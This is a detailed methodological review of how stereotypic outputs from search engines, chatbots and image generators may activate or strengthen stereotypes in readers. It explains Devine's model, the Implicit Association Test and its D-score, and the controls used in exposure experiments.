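# Implicit stereotypes in people who read automated outputs: measurement, effects and interface design

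## What it means for an automated output to activate a stereotype

A stereotype is a belief or mental association that links a social group with a trait or role. Search engines, chatbots and image generators reproduce many stereotypes because they draw on what people have written, searched for and photographed. For example, Google's autocomplete, which guesses the rest of a query as the user types, suggested "men need to have sexual relations" after the Spanish words for "men need". Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, collected such suggestions, showed them to Spanish speakers, and recorded both how much each person agreed and how long they took to answer.

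A reader can reject a stereotypical sentence outright and still have it come to mind the next time men are mentioned. Whether an output "affects" its readers therefore depends on which change in the reader is meant.

### Activation, agreement and application

Stereotype activation means that a stereotype comes to mind more readily, whether or not the person believes it or acts on it. Agreement, which some papers call endorsement, is how far a person says the stereotype is true. Application is using the stereotype to judge someone or make a decision about them. Researchers look for activation with implicit measures, which infer associations from performance, usually response speed. They look for agreement with explicit measures, which ask people directly. To study application, they need a further task, such as having people choose between job candidates.

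Activation, agreement and application can each change without the others. Suppose an office manager sees the autocomplete suggestion about men and sex and thinks it is crude nonsense. For the next few minutes, the word "man" may still bring sex to mind a little faster than before, but only activation has changed, because she would still reject the stereotype on any questionnaire. Her colleague already makes the link as fast as he ever will, but he knows that autocomplete reflects what many people type, takes the suggestion as a sign that there is some truth in it, and moves from "neutral" to "agree". He treats the men in the office as before, so only his agreement has changed. The manager then receives a complaint about a male employee's remarks. She would judge the remarks themselves if she had an hour to read it, but would excuse them as the way men are if she had only two minutes. Her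 association and opinion are the same in both cases, and only the application differs.

Laboratory work on time pressure has found something close to this last case. *On the Roles of Stereotype Activation and Application in Diminishing Implicit Bias* reports experiments that varied how long participants had to intervene in their own stereotyping. It separates activation from application using multinomial modelling, a statistical technique that estimates the hidden steps behind a response. With more time, participants applied the stereotype less and their judgements were less stereotypic. But activation increased, apparently because they engaged longer with the stereotypic material, and it was highest where judgements were least stereotypic. An experimenter who looked only at judgements would have concluded that the stereotype had weakened.

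### Knowing a stereotype and believing it

The psychologist Patricia Devine gave the best-known account of how activating a stereotype differs from believing it. *Stereotypes and Prejudice* (Devine, 1989) argued that people can know a stereotype without accepting it. Several earlier theorists had held that prejudice follows inevitably from ordinary categorisation, because everyone learns the stereotypes of their society and so applies them. Children learn stereotypes before they can question them, so a stereotype has a longer history of use than any belief the person forms later. In Devine's model, it therefore comes to mind automatically, without intention or effort, when the person sees a group member or a symbol of the group. Setting it aside in favour of one's own beliefs is a controlled process, which takes intention, attention and time.

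Three studies tested parts of the model, using White psychology students and the stereotype of Black Americans. In the first, 40 students listed the content of the cultural stereotype, whether or not they believed it, and then completed a questionnaire on racial attitudes. High- and low-prejudice students gave similar lists, and two judges could not tell from a list which group its writer belonged to.

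The second study tested activation itself. Words appeared for 80 milliseconds away from the centre of the students' gaze, each followed immediately by a jumble of letters. People who tried to guess such words got 20 right out of 1,200. Depending on the condition, 20 or 80 of the 100 words related to the stereotype, and none mentioned hostility. The 78 students in the main part of the study then read about Donald, a man of unstated race who does ambiguous things such as refusing to pay his rent until the landlord repaints his apartment. Students shown 80 stereotype words rated Donald as more hostile than students shown 20 did (7.52 against 6.87 on a ten-point scale), but the two groups' ratings of him on unrelated traits hardly differed. The effect did not differ reliably between high- and low-prejudice students.

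High- and low-prejudice participants diverged in the third study, where 67 students had ten minutes to list their own thoughts about Black Americans anonymously. Themes of hostility or violence appeared in 60% of the high-prejudice lists and 9% of the low-prejudice ones. Devine compares an automatic stereotype to a bad habit that a person who has decided to break it must still catch every time, until the new response is practised enough to compete.

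The weakest claim is that activation is equally strong in everybody. The second study divided 78 students among eight groups, so its failure to find a difference between high- and low-prejudice people is weak evidence that none exists. Among low-prejudice students, the effect reversed slightly for one of the two word lists. Locke, MacLeod and Walker (1994), in *Automatic and controlled activation of stereotypes*, criticised the experimental evidence on several grounds and proposed a different method. Moskowitz, Gollwitzer and colleagues (1999) accepted that activation and application are separate but disputed that activation is inevitable. They proposed that a person's goals can hold it back before any conscious effort begins.

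Devine's word lists also mixed names for the group with stereotypic words such as "lazy" and "athletic", so the study is a poor guide to what happens when someone merely meets a Black person. It is more relevant to reading a stereotypic output, which presents the group and the trait together. The large difference is that someone reading a search suggestion can see it and has time to object.

### How exposure might act

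Suppose an experiment finds that people link men with sex faster after reading the automated suggestion. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this kind of effect, and they lead to different expectations about harm.

On the pairing account, two ideas that are repeatedly active at the same time become linked, so that one later calls up the other. The link forms whether or not the person accepts any statement about them. Gawronski and Bodenhausen (2018), in *Evaluative Conditioning From the Perspective of the Associative-Propositional Evaluation Model*, illustrate this with aspirin. Someone who keeps hearing that aspirin relieves headaches may come to associate it with headaches, which are unpleasant, while knowing that it is the remedy. They also describe an experiment by Moran and Bar-Anan in which neutral items either started or stopped a pleasant or an unpleasant sound. In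 their stated opinions, participants preferred an item that stopped an unpleasant sound to one that stopped a pleasant sound. On an implicit measure, they favoured items that had occurred together with a pleasant sound, even items that had stopped it. By the same logic, a reader who dismisses the search suggestion may still link "men" with "sex" after seeing the words together.

In other experiments of this type, implicit scores instead followed the stated relation, and Gawronski and Bodenhausen call the evidence far from conclusive. The evidence also concerns liking for objects more than beliefs about groups. On groups, the essay *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism* cites a meta-analysis of more than two hundred studies in which pairing had replicable but small effects on implicit bias.

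On the accessibility account, an automated output can activate a stereotype without teaching the reader anything new. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, treat an implicit score as a measure of how easily a concept comes to mind at that moment, which depends partly on the person and partly on their recent surroundings. In their example, a student walks past a Confederate monument on the way to class and arrives with anti-Black associations briefly more accessible. Consistent with this, people in experiments show lower anti-Black implicit bias after seeing Black Americans at church or a family barbecue than after seeing them in prison. A stereotypic output would likewise make the stereotype easier to recall for a while.

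In the accepted-claim account, people treat the output as information, decide that it is probably true, and store it as such. The second manager in the example above did this. How much the output changes people depends on how credible they find it and on what it asserts. Some psychologists, including Jan De Houwer, hold that pairing effects come about the same way, because people draw a conclusion from the pairing. Gawronski and Bodenhausen think that both kinds of learning operate, often at once. A faster response on an implicit measure doesn't show which view is right, since a person who accepts a claim will also link its two halves more quickly.

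### Where the accounts part

The accounts differ most in what they imply about how long an effect lasts, what happens when the output contradicts the stereotype, and what happens to people who already have a strong association. The entries below are expectations based on the logic of each account, and experimenters have tested some of them far more than others.

| Account | Duration | Counter-stereotypic output | Readers with a strong association |
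|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | Accumulates with repetition and should outlast the session | Builds a competing link slowly, so one showing does little | A few more pairings add almost nothing |
| Accessibility | Short, unless the surroundings keep supplying examples | Acts as fast as stereotypic output and fades as fast | Little rise, since the stereotype already comes easily; more room for a fall |
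| Accepted claim | As long as the reader goes on believing it | Works if the reader finds it credible | No news for those who believe it; those who know the stereotype but doubt it can still shift |

The most useful result on duration comes from a 2016 project by Lai and colleagues, which tested nine treatments for reducing implicit racial bias on 18 college campuses. All nine lowered scores on the immediate test, but none of the reductions lasted until the follow-up. This seems to favour the accessibility account, but it does not refute the pairing account, because one session adds very few pairings to those a person meets over a lifetime, and people may see the same stereotype in search results for years. The participants also did not simply return to their old scores. When Payne and colleagues reanalysed the data, the correlation between a person's first and second scores was only .25,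 while the correlation between a campus's first and second averages was .72. They conclude that the surroundings are stable and individual scores are mostly noise. Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, answer that implicit bias does belong to individuals and that the tests measure it with a great deal of error. On either view, one person's change between two tests means little, and exposure research can learn more from differences between groups.

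Gawronski and Bodenhausen distinguish between negating a thought and affirming its opposite. Someone who rejects the thought "old people are bad drivers" as false may give a fair opinion when asked but still react negatively on an implicit measure, because the rejection leaves the association between old people and bad driving in place and may even strengthen it. Affirming that old people are good drivers creates a different association. On this view, a chatbot that replies "it is a myth that men need sex" would do less to change the reader's associations than one that describes men in other terms.

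The effect of a correction also depends on its timing. In experiments by Peters and Gawronski, participants read statements about strangers and learned immediately which ones were false. Their implicit reactions then followed the truth as closely as their stated opinions did. Gawronski and Bodenhausen acknowledge that this result goes against the pairing account. When the correction was delayed, implicit reactions followed the truth less closely than stated opinions did. If these findings carry over to machine output, a warning beside a stereotypic sentence should change implicit reactions more than a correction the next day.

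In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues showed people generated images of workers in various occupations, then tested how strongly they linked men with brilliance. Stereotypic images did not raise implicit scores above those of a comparison group. Images that reversed the usual genders led to lower scores than a comparison group's in the first two studies but not the third, and stated beliefs did not change. Sim and colleagues suggest that brief exposure may be too little to strengthen an association that is already strong. That is a reasonable guess made after the fact, but the comparison group in the first study averaged 0.20 on a score that can reach 2, so the test had plenty of room to show an increase. The drop in the first two studies, with stated beliefs unchanged, fits pairing or accessibility better than it fits people accepting a claim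 about women's intelligence.

### The outputs that researchers have studied

The outputs studied include text (search suggestions, chatbot answers and generated passages), labels attached to people or photographs, recommendations about people such as whom to hire, image search results and generated pictures, and suggestions that appear while someone is writing. They differ in how much they state. A search suggestion can be a whole sentence, true or false, and a label or recommendation is a claim about one individual. A picture of a male physicist is not a claim about men, so it can affect beliefs about them only through association or a conclusion that the viewer draws alone. Writing suggestions differ in another way, because a user who accepts a stereotyped one puts the stereotype into their own text.

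Other studies give implicit-bias tests to the models themselves. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the Implicit Association Test, a sorting task that compares people's response speeds, into a word-pairing prompt for eight language models, and found stereotypic pairings for 19 of 21 stereotypes. The study tested only what the models write, with no readers, so it doesn't show whether reading such text strengthens a person's stereotypes.

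## How implicit associations and stereotype agreement are measured

Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues published the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998, and Bai and colleagues later turned it into a prompt for language models. In the original test, people sort words or pictures as fast as possible with two keys. Researchers compare how fast each person sorts when two ideas share a key and when they are on opposite keys. The test assumes that easier mental tasks take less time, so faster sorting when two ideas share a key suggests that the person associates them more readily. Lane, Banaji and colleagues (2007), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, trace this reasoning to the nineteenth-century physiologist F. C. Donders, whose subjects responded to a signal on their right more slowly, and with more mistakes, when they had to use the left hand.

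The first published IAT used flowers and insects. Most people sort faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed. Entomologists show a smaller gap, which is some evidence that the test detects real differences between people. To measure a stereotype instead of a preference, researchers replace the flowers and insects with two social groups, and the pleasant and unpleasant words with two roles or traits.

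### The seven blocks of the gender-career test

Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025), in *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*, gave the gender-career version to more than 1,200 people in the United States who had just read short social-media exchanges. The test has four lists of seven words:

- Female names: Anna, Emily, Gina, Julia, Rebecca, Sarah, Susan
- Male names: Arthur, Ben, Daniel, Jeffrey, John, Paul, Timothy
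- Career words: office, salary, business, management, professional, corporation, career
- Family words: home, wedding, parents, children, marriage, relatives, family

One word appears at a time, and the person presses the key for its category. The test has seven blocks of trials. The standard layout below comes from *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji, 2003).

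| Block | Left key | Right key | Trials, standard test | Trials, Kiritchenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Female names | Male names | 20 | 14 |
| 2 | Family | Career | 20 | 14 |
| 3 | Female names and family | Male names and career | 20 | 28 |
| 4 | Female names and family | Male names and career | 40 | 28 |
| 5 | Male names | Female names | 20 | 14 |
| 6 | Male names and family | Female names and career | 20 | 28 |
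| 7 | Male names and family | Female names and career | 40 | 28 |

Blocks 1, 2 and 5 teach the person which key goes with which category. In Blocks 3 and 4, "Susan" and "wedding" both need the left key, and "Paul" and "salary" both need the right. A person who links women with home finds this easy, because confusing two categories that share a key still leads to the correct key press. In Blocks 6 and 7, "wedding" shares a key with "Paul", and the same person hesitates or presses the wrong key more often. The person only sorts words into categories and is never asked for an opinion about women and work.

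Small details of the procedure affect the result. In the four combined blocks, names strictly alternate with career and family words, so the person has to keep switching between two kinds of decision. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) report in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* that pilot tests consistently gave larger effects with this alternation. The pairing that comes first also tends to look stronger, because practice with it interferes with the other. In the 2003 paper, the correlation between people's scores and the order they had received averaged .28 for a gender-science IAT, but only .02 for a race IAT with 40 practice trials in Block 5 instead of 20.

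Researchers therefore usually lengthen Block 5, give half the participants the opposite order, or do both. Kiritchenko and colleagues describe the stereotypic pairing as coming first. If every participant took the test in that order, the average scores are probably somewhat too high, but by about the same amount in every group compared.

### From response times to a D-score

The D-score is the difference in mean response time between the two pairings, divided by the person's own variability. The 2003 paper sets out the calculation, which Kiritchenko and colleagues follow closely:

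1. Drop every trial that took longer than 10,000 milliseconds.
2. Exclude anyone who answered in under 300 milliseconds on more than 10% of trials.
3. For each of Blocks 3, 4, 6 and 7, find the mean time of the correct responses.
4. Find the standard deviation of all trials in Blocks 3 and 6 taken together, and do the same for Blocks 4 and 7.
5. Replace the time of each wrong response with the mean from step 3 for that block, plus 600 milliseconds.
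6. Average each block again. Subtract the Block 3 mean from the Block 6 mean, and the Block 4 mean from the Block 7 mean.
7. Divide each difference by its standard deviation from step 4, and average the two results.

With M for a block mean and SD for a standard deviation, this gives:

D = ½ × [ (M6 − M3) / SD(3 and 6) + (M7 − M4) / SD(4 and 7) ]

A positive score means the person was slower when women shared a key with careers. If the person did the counter-stereotypic pairing first, the researcher reverses the subtraction.

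A hypothetical participant averages 760 milliseconds in Block 3 and 860 in Block 6, with a standard deviation of 250. The difference of 100, divided by 250, is 0.40. She averages 720 in Block 4 and 780 in Block 7, with a standard deviation of 200, which gives 60 divided by 200, or 0.30. Her D-score is the average of the two, 0.35. Lane and colleagues report a similar mean D-score, 0.39, for 83,084 gender-career tests taken on a public website.

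The conclusions of exposure experiments often depend on differences in D of about 0.10. For this participant, a fall of 0.10 would mean that the gap between pairings shrank by 25 milliseconds in the practice blocks (0.10 × 250) and by 20 in the test blocks (0.10 × 200). Her D would be 0.25, and she would still sort faster under the stereotypic pairing, by 75 milliseconds in the practice blocks and 40 in the test blocks. Changes of 20 to 25 milliseconds are small compared with responses that take three-quarters of a second.

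Errors can just as easily produce a difference of this size. In a block of 28 trials, one extra error adds about 21 milliseconds (600 ÷ 28) to the mean. If the same participant made one more error in each of Blocks 6 and 7, her D would rise by almost 0.10 with no change in the speed of her correct responses.

The 2003 paper chose these rules by comparing many ways of scoring the results of thousands of website visitors. IAT scores matched people's self-reports better when errors were kept than when they were deleted, which makes sense if a hard pairing causes mistakes as well as delays. The exclusion rule removes people who press keys without reading. In one of the data sets, people who broke this rule made errors on 35.7% of trials, compared with 8.7% for everyone else. Kiritchenko and colleagues excluded 23 of about 1,270 participants under this rule.

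The D-score divides the difference in response times by the person's own standard deviation, which reduces the influence of general response speed. People who respond slowly also show larger gaps in milliseconds, so a plain difference would make an older person look more biased than a younger one with the same associations. Any experiment whose groups differ in age needs this correction. Under the older scoring method, the correlation between the size of a person's IAT effect and their average response time was .16, or .25 without a logarithmic adjustment. With D-scores it was below .05.

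D resembles Cohen's d, the difference between two means in units of standard deviation. Cohen's d divides by the spread within each set of scores, whereas D divides by the standard deviation of both blocks combined into one set, which also reflects the gap between their means. When the blocks are equally long, the square of this divisor is the squared spread within blocks plus the square of half the gap. The divisor is therefore always at least half the gap, so D can't go above 2 or below −2.

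Laboratories score these tests differently. *Reflecting upon Similarities and Differences among the IAT, the IRAP*, a 2025 comparison of three such tests, describes the other common penalty for errors, in which the clock keeps running until the person presses the right key. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* removed trials faster than 400 milliseconds and used no built-in penalty. A D of 0.30 in one study is therefore only roughly comparable to a D of 0.30 in another.

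Psychologists have also argued about the zero point. A D of zero means equal speed under both pairings, which the test's designers interpret as no difference in association. Blanton and colleagues argued that for racial attitudes the neutral point lies about half a standard deviation higher, so the test labels too many people as biased. The 2021 guidelines support the original interpretation with a meta-analysis of 36 studies. The dispute matters a great deal for claims that most people are biased, but it hardly affects comparisons between readers of stereotypic and neutral output, because moving the zero point shifts both groups' scores equally.

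### Why the gender-brilliance test uses "friendly"

An IAT score is relative, so the invented participant could have scored 0.35 with a strong link between women and family and no special link between men and careers, or with a strong link between men and careers and no special link between women and family. The score therefore depends partly on which categories the test contrasts.

Sim and colleagues gave the gender-brilliance IAT to people who had viewed generated images. It measures how strongly people link men rather than women with exceptional intelligence. Participants sort words using the E and I keys. The female words are "female", "woman", "women", "she" and "her", and the male words are "male", "man", "men", "he" and "him". The brilliance words are "genius", "brilliant", "smart" and "brainiac". The contrasting category, "friendly", contains "friendly", "outgoing", "kindly" and "chatty".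 A positive score means that participants were faster when male words shared a key with brilliance words.

Using "stupid" as the opposite of "smart" would spoil the test. "Smart" is pleasant and "stupid" is unpleasant, so participants could sort by pleasantness and ignore intelligence, and the researcher would be measuring which gender they prefer. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022) note in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* that people tend to feel more positively about women while ascribing more competence to men. A participant with both tendencies could sort women with "smart" quickly because she likes both, and her score would not show the stereotype.

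The 2021 guidelines describe how Rudman and colleagues solved the same problem in a test of whether people link men with strength. One solution was to match the words for pleasantness, using "fight" and "mighty" for strong and "feeble" and "gentle" for weak. The other was to contrast strength with a pleasant trait that people associate with women, such as warmth. This is much easier than matching words, but the score then mixes two stereotypes, men as strong and women as warm.

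"Friendly" has the same problem, and "chatty" is a cliché about women. Sim and colleagues respond that the link between men and brilliance also appears when the contrasting trait is "funny", "creative" or "beautiful", so the association with brilliance seems to account for most of the effect. This is a good reason to trust the test as a measure of people's initial associations. It is less helpful for telling which association changed if a score falls, since a stronger link between men and friendliness would also lower the score.

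### Implicit measures that work differently

In sequential priming, a word or face called the prime appears briefly before a second item, and the participant responds only to the second. In one version, lexical decision, the second item is a string of letters, and the participant judges whether it is a real word. If someone recognises "nurse" faster after "woman" than after "man", the idea of a nurse comes to mind more readily after "woman". In evaluative priming, the second item is a word, and the participant judges whether it is good or bad.

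Priming fits the definition of activation better than the IAT does, because participants never have to sort anyone by gender. It can also separate associations that the IAT combines. A researcher can add a neutral prime, such as a row of letters, to test whether "woman" makes people recognise "kitchen" faster and, separately, whether "man" makes them recognise "salary" faster. But each comparison relies on small differences in speed and needs many trials. Devine's second study also used primes, but it measured how people later judged a stranger rather than how fast they recognised a word.

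The affect misattribution procedure uses people's judgements rather than their response times. A photograph appears for a fraction of a second, followed by an unfamiliar symbol, often a Chinese character shown to people who can't read Chinese. Participants are told to ignore the photograph and say whether the symbol is more or less pleasant than average. If someone calls the symbol pleasant on 60% of trials after young faces and on 45% after old ones, the 15-point difference measures how the faces affected the judgement. The procedure's inventors suspected that people fail to correct for the photograph because they do not notice its influence on any single trial.

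Because the answers are untimed, slow typists and older readers are at no disadvantage. But the standard question is about liking, so researchers studying a stereotype have to change it, for example by asking whether the symbol looks like the name of a scientist or of a nurse, and then show that the new version works.

The single-category IAT keeps the sorting task but drops one of the four categories. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups*, used it to study stereotypes about AI, which has no natural opposite to serve as the fourth category. In such a test, words for AI first share a key with words for men, while words for women are alone on the other key. The words for AI then switch to the key for women. Across four such tests, 97 participants linked AI more with men, the young, the rich and white people,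 and their answers to direct questions showed the same pattern.

A single-category test is attractive for research on exposure because the category could be women. A researcher could see whether participants had come to pair women more easily with brilliance than with friendliness, without associations about men affecting the result. The score would still be relative because it compares two traits.

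### Asking people directly

Direct questions about a stereotype can measure different things even when they look interchangeable. Kiritchenko and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with five statements on a slider from 0 to 100. One was that women are generally not as smart as men, and another was that a school should call the mother rather than the father when a child falls ill and both parents work. Two of the statements were egalitarian, such as one saying that women can think just as logically as men. The researchers subtracted the ratings for those two from 100, so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the stereotype, and then averaged all five. The mean was 17, so most people mostly disagreed with the stereotypes.

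The questionnaire in the 2003 IAT paper instead asked how strongly people associate science with males and liberal arts with females. Someone could honestly answer "strongly" while believing the association is unfair and false. This kind of item measures the associations people report having, while the sliders of Kiritchenko and colleagues measure agreement. Sim and colleagues measured both, using an eight-item scale on whether geniuses are more likely to be male and single questions on which gender goes with brilliance and which with friendliness. A paper that reports no change in "explicit bias" should make clear which kind of question its participants answered.

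Direct answers and IAT scores often disagree. On the public website, Lane and colleagues found a correlation of .16 between gender-career scores and self-reports. Kiritchenko and colleagues found essentially no correlation among men or women. In their comparison group, women had higher implicit scores than men (0.55 against 0.42) but agreed less with the stereotypes (0.14 against 0.22, after division by 100). The strength of the correlation depends heavily on the topic. In the 2003 data, IAT scores correlated with stated preference at about .78 for George W. Bush versus Al Gore, and at about .17 for young versus old people. Supporters of a candidate mostly have no reason to hide or second-guess their preference.

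Researchers can also ask readers to rate how accurate a particular claim is. If a chatbot says that most nurses are women, a reader may rate the claim as very accurate, because it is true in many countries, without thinking that women make better nurses. The same reader may rate "women are naturally suited to nursing" as inaccurate. Accuracy ratings are the right way to find out whether people treat an output as information, which is the central question in the accepted-claim account. On their own, they can't show that a general belief about women has changed.

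A less direct approach is to have people choose traits for someone they have read about. Before the experiment, a separate group rates each trait from feminine (−1) to masculine (+1). If a participant describes an engineer as "decisive" (+0.5), "ambitious" (+0.4) and "caring" (−0.6), the engineer's score is the average, +0.1. Researchers can compare the scores given by participants who read about the same engineer under a man's name or a woman's name. Participants never see a stereotype to accept or reject, so it is harder for them to give the answer that looks best. However, because they are judging a person, the score partly measures stereotype application.

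### Counting answers so that no one's is visible

People may understate views that they expect others to dislike, which researchers call social desirability bias. The list method is one way to reduce this bias. Kiritchenko and colleagues showed participants a list of harmless statements, such as that beer is better than wine or that historical novels are boring, and asked how many they agreed with, but not which ones. A random half of the participants saw the same list with one more statement, that men are better leaders than women.

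The researcher recovers the answer for the group by subtraction. Suppose that people with the four-item list agree with 1.90 statements on average and people with the five-item list agree with 2.01. Because people were assigned to the lists at random, the harmless items should contribute equally to both averages. The difference of 0.11 is the share of people who agreed with the added statement, or 11%. Kiritchenko and colleagues report this figure for the statement that men are better leaders. They report about 42% for the statement that women are better caretakers than men, which they added to a separate list.

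Kiritchenko and colleagues observe that these levels are higher than those on their sliders. But the statements were different, and a mean of 17 on an agreement scale does not mean that 17% of people agree. To show that secrecy made people more candid, they would have needed to use the same statement on both the slider and the list.

Privacy also makes the estimate imprecise, because respondents' views on beer and novels affect their answers too. If answers to the list have a standard deviation of about 1, as four independent fifty-fifty statements would give, then comparing two halves of a sample of 1,247 yields an estimate with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Within one of the study's four treatment groups, the margin is about 22 points. Averaging the two lists, as Kiritchenko and colleagues did, narrows it somewhat. The method suits large surveys of how common a view is,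 but it is poorly suited to detecting whether ten short messages changed that view. It also gives no score for any individual, so researchers cannot correlate it with each person's D-score.

### Why the time taken to rate a statement is different

The rating times that Serrano and colleagues recorded are not an implicit measure, even though the IAT also uses response times, because people who rate a statement are reporting an opinion. The 2021 guidelines call the IAT indirect because its instructions never ask for such a report.

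Rating times also have no matched comparison. On the IAT, the same person sorts "salary" under both pairings, so the effects of the word's length and familiarity cancel out when the researcher subtracts one pairing's times from the other's. The time taken to rate "men need to have sexual relations" includes reading the sentence, interpreting it, forming a view and finding the right point on the scale. A longer or odder sentence takes longer whatever the reader's associations. Researchers also cannot infer agreement from speed, because someone who finds the sentence obviously true and someone who finds it obviously offensive may both answer in two seconds.

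Rating time may show hesitation or how closely people read. To measure associations, a researcher would also need to compare matched sentences about men and women, and even then the times would reflect how easily people choose a rating as well as how readily they associate the ideas.

### Whether "implicit" means "unconscious"

Newspapers and training courses often describe the IAT as a measure of unconscious bias, but the 2021 guidelines use "implicit" only to mean that the measurement is indirect. De Houwer and colleagues prefer to treat it as a synonym for "automatic". *What moderates implicit explicit consistency* lists four marks of an automatic process: lack of intention, lack of awareness, lack of control, and efficiency. A response can have some of these without the others. For example, a person may know that "nurse" makes her think of a woman and be unable to stop it.

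Rahmani Azad and colleagues tested awareness by asking people to predict their own IAT scores. The pandemic cut recruitment short, leaving 86 participants, nearly all students at the University of Cologne. They read a short explanation of spontaneous reactions and practised on an IAT about cats and dogs. The five main tests covered gender stereotypes about mathematics and language, sports and arts, career and family, rational and emotional, and self-interest and concern for others. Before taking any of these, participants looked at the pictures and words in each test and predicted their result.

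The average correlation between each person's five predictions and their five scores was .63, and the median was .76. Participants had also rated directly how much they associated each trait with men or women, and those ratings followed the scores less closely (.52). When the analysis included both, the predictions were still almost as strongly related to the scores (.60), but the direct ratings were barely related to them (.07). People apparently knew something about their reactions that they left out or overruled when they gave the direct ratings.

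Much of that accuracy came from shared knowledge. Anyone who has grown up with gender stereotypes can guess that most people will be faster when men are paired with mathematics. When the researchers matched each person's scores with the predictions of another participant chosen at random, the average correlation was still .56. It never exceeded .62 across 1,000 random rematchings, so people's own predictions were always more accurate, but only modestly. Across participants, the correlation between predictions and scores was only .24, which suggests that people knew which of their stereotypes was strongest but not whether theirs were stronger than other people's.

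The result extends beyond German students and gender. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 replications of an earlier study in which people predicted their IAT results for five pairs of social groups. The average within-person effect was .44, with .47 in laboratories and .27 online. *Awareness and Calibration* (2024) extended the method to baked goods and found an average of .41. Most studies of automated output recruit participants online, so the online figure of .27 is probably the better guide to those participants.

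*Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* challenges the idea that people can observe their own implicit associations. It reports eight experiments with 6,794 participants, using learning tasks that moved implicit and stated attitudes in opposite directions. If participants could observe their implicit attitudes, their predictions of those attitudes should have followed them, but on average the predictions followed the stated attitudes. Individual predictions were still associated with implicit scores, at .38 among people whose two attitudes agreed and .11 among those whose attitudes conflicted. The paper concludes that implicit attitudes are largely unconscious and that people mostly predict them by inference from other things they know.

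This is the better test of introspection because it removes the most obvious basis for an educated guess. But it concerns liking, and attitudes that people had only just acquired in an experiment. Someone who has linked women with nursing since childhood has had decades to notice the link. People can predict a good part of their own pattern of results for familiar stereotypes, such as those that search engines and image generators repeat, whether by introspection or by inference. A higher IAT score after exposure is therefore not evidence that something has happened outside the reader's awareness.

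Predicting IAT scores also affects people's direct ratings. After the Cologne participants had predicted their scores and taken the five tests, their direct ratings moved towards their IAT scores, although nobody had told them their results. In earlier experiments that Rahmani Azad and colleagues describe, people who took an IAT without first predicting their result showed no such shift. Experimenters who give the IAT before the questionnaire, as Kiritchenko and colleagues did, can therefore probably assume that the test doesn't affect the later answers, unless they ask for predictions in between.

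## How exposure experiments are controlled, and what a changed score shows

Suppose a few hundred people read stereotypic search suggestions and then average 0.45 on the gender-career IAT, a little above the 0.39 that Lane and colleagues reported for visitors to a public website. The suggestions may have strengthened the readers' associations, but the readers may also have started with stronger associations than the website's visitors, become tired from the reading, or guessed what the researcher hoped to find. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher needs a comparison group that differs only in not having seen the stereotype.

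### What each control rules out

Random assignment helps separate the effects of exposure from differences that participants already had. Sim and colleagues found that participants who used image generators more often also expressed more sexist views. Years of seeing stereotypic pictures could have caused this, but people who already hold such views may be more interested in image generators. If a computer randomly decides who sees which pictures, earlier habits and opinions even out across the groups, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. But if stereotypic output annoys some readers so much that they quit the study, those who remain are no longer comparable with the other groups.

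A control group that sees only neutral outputs helps show which kind of exposure changed the scores. Sim and colleagues showed one group only pictures from prompts with no link to either gender, such as "a bird" and "a DVD". Without that group, a gap between people who saw stereotypic pictures and people who saw counter-stereotypic ones could mean that the stereotypic pictures raised scores, that the counter-stereotypic pictures lowered them, or both.

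The neutral task should also be about as tiring as the others. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, combined 492 experiments and found that wearing people out, for instance by having them hold a long number in mind, raised implicit scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That is as much as rehearsing the stereotype did. (The rise came from student samples; in the others the estimate pointed the other way.)

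In their second study, Sim and colleagues added a baseline group that took the IAT without seeing any output first, in case neutral output affects scores by itself. It might, because Wang and colleagues found that people associate AI with men, so even a generated picture of a bird could bring men to mind.

A cover story keeps participants from working out the purpose of the study. Sim and colleagues told participants they were evaluating a prototype image generator, and asked them to count how many of the four pictures in each set looked like real photographs. The counting also made people look at every picture. A recall check asks people afterwards what they saw, so that researchers can tell whether a stereotype had no effect or people didn't read it. The check should come after the IAT, because a question about how many of the physicists were men reveals what the study is about. The main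 analysis should still include people who fail the check. Stereotypic output may be more memorable than neutral output, in which case excluding people who fail would remove more of the neutral group than of the stereotype group.

Drawing stimuli at random from a pool prevents one odd item from producing the result. For each occupation, Sim and colleagues generated 100 pictures without specifying gender and another 100 split evenly between women and men, and each participant saw a random four from the relevant set. Kiritchenko and colleagues instead had everyone in the stereotype group read the same five claims, including that women drive badly and are bad at science, so any effect can strictly be attributed only to those five sentences.

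Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, which stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that supports their hypothesis. Forscher and colleagues estimated that implicit effects that were not statistically significant were only 0.37 times as likely to appear in their collection as chance would predict. Some researchers had presumably left such results unpublished or reanalysed the data until the results became significant.

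Subgroup tests create a similar problem within a single study. Kiritchenko and colleagues compared three treatments with a control group and looked at the results by age and gender. With two age groups and two genders, that makes 12 comparisons. If no treatment had any effect, the chance that at least one comparison would cross the usual 5% threshold is roughly 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.4%.

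### Testing once or twice

IAT scores fall on a second test even when nothing happens in between, so a change in scores from before to after people read an output may not be due to the output. Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, tested ways of lowering scores on a race IAT. In the larger of their two studies, the untreated control group averaged 0.58 on the first test and 0.48 on the second. This is a practice effect, probably because people handle the awkward pairing better once they have met it.

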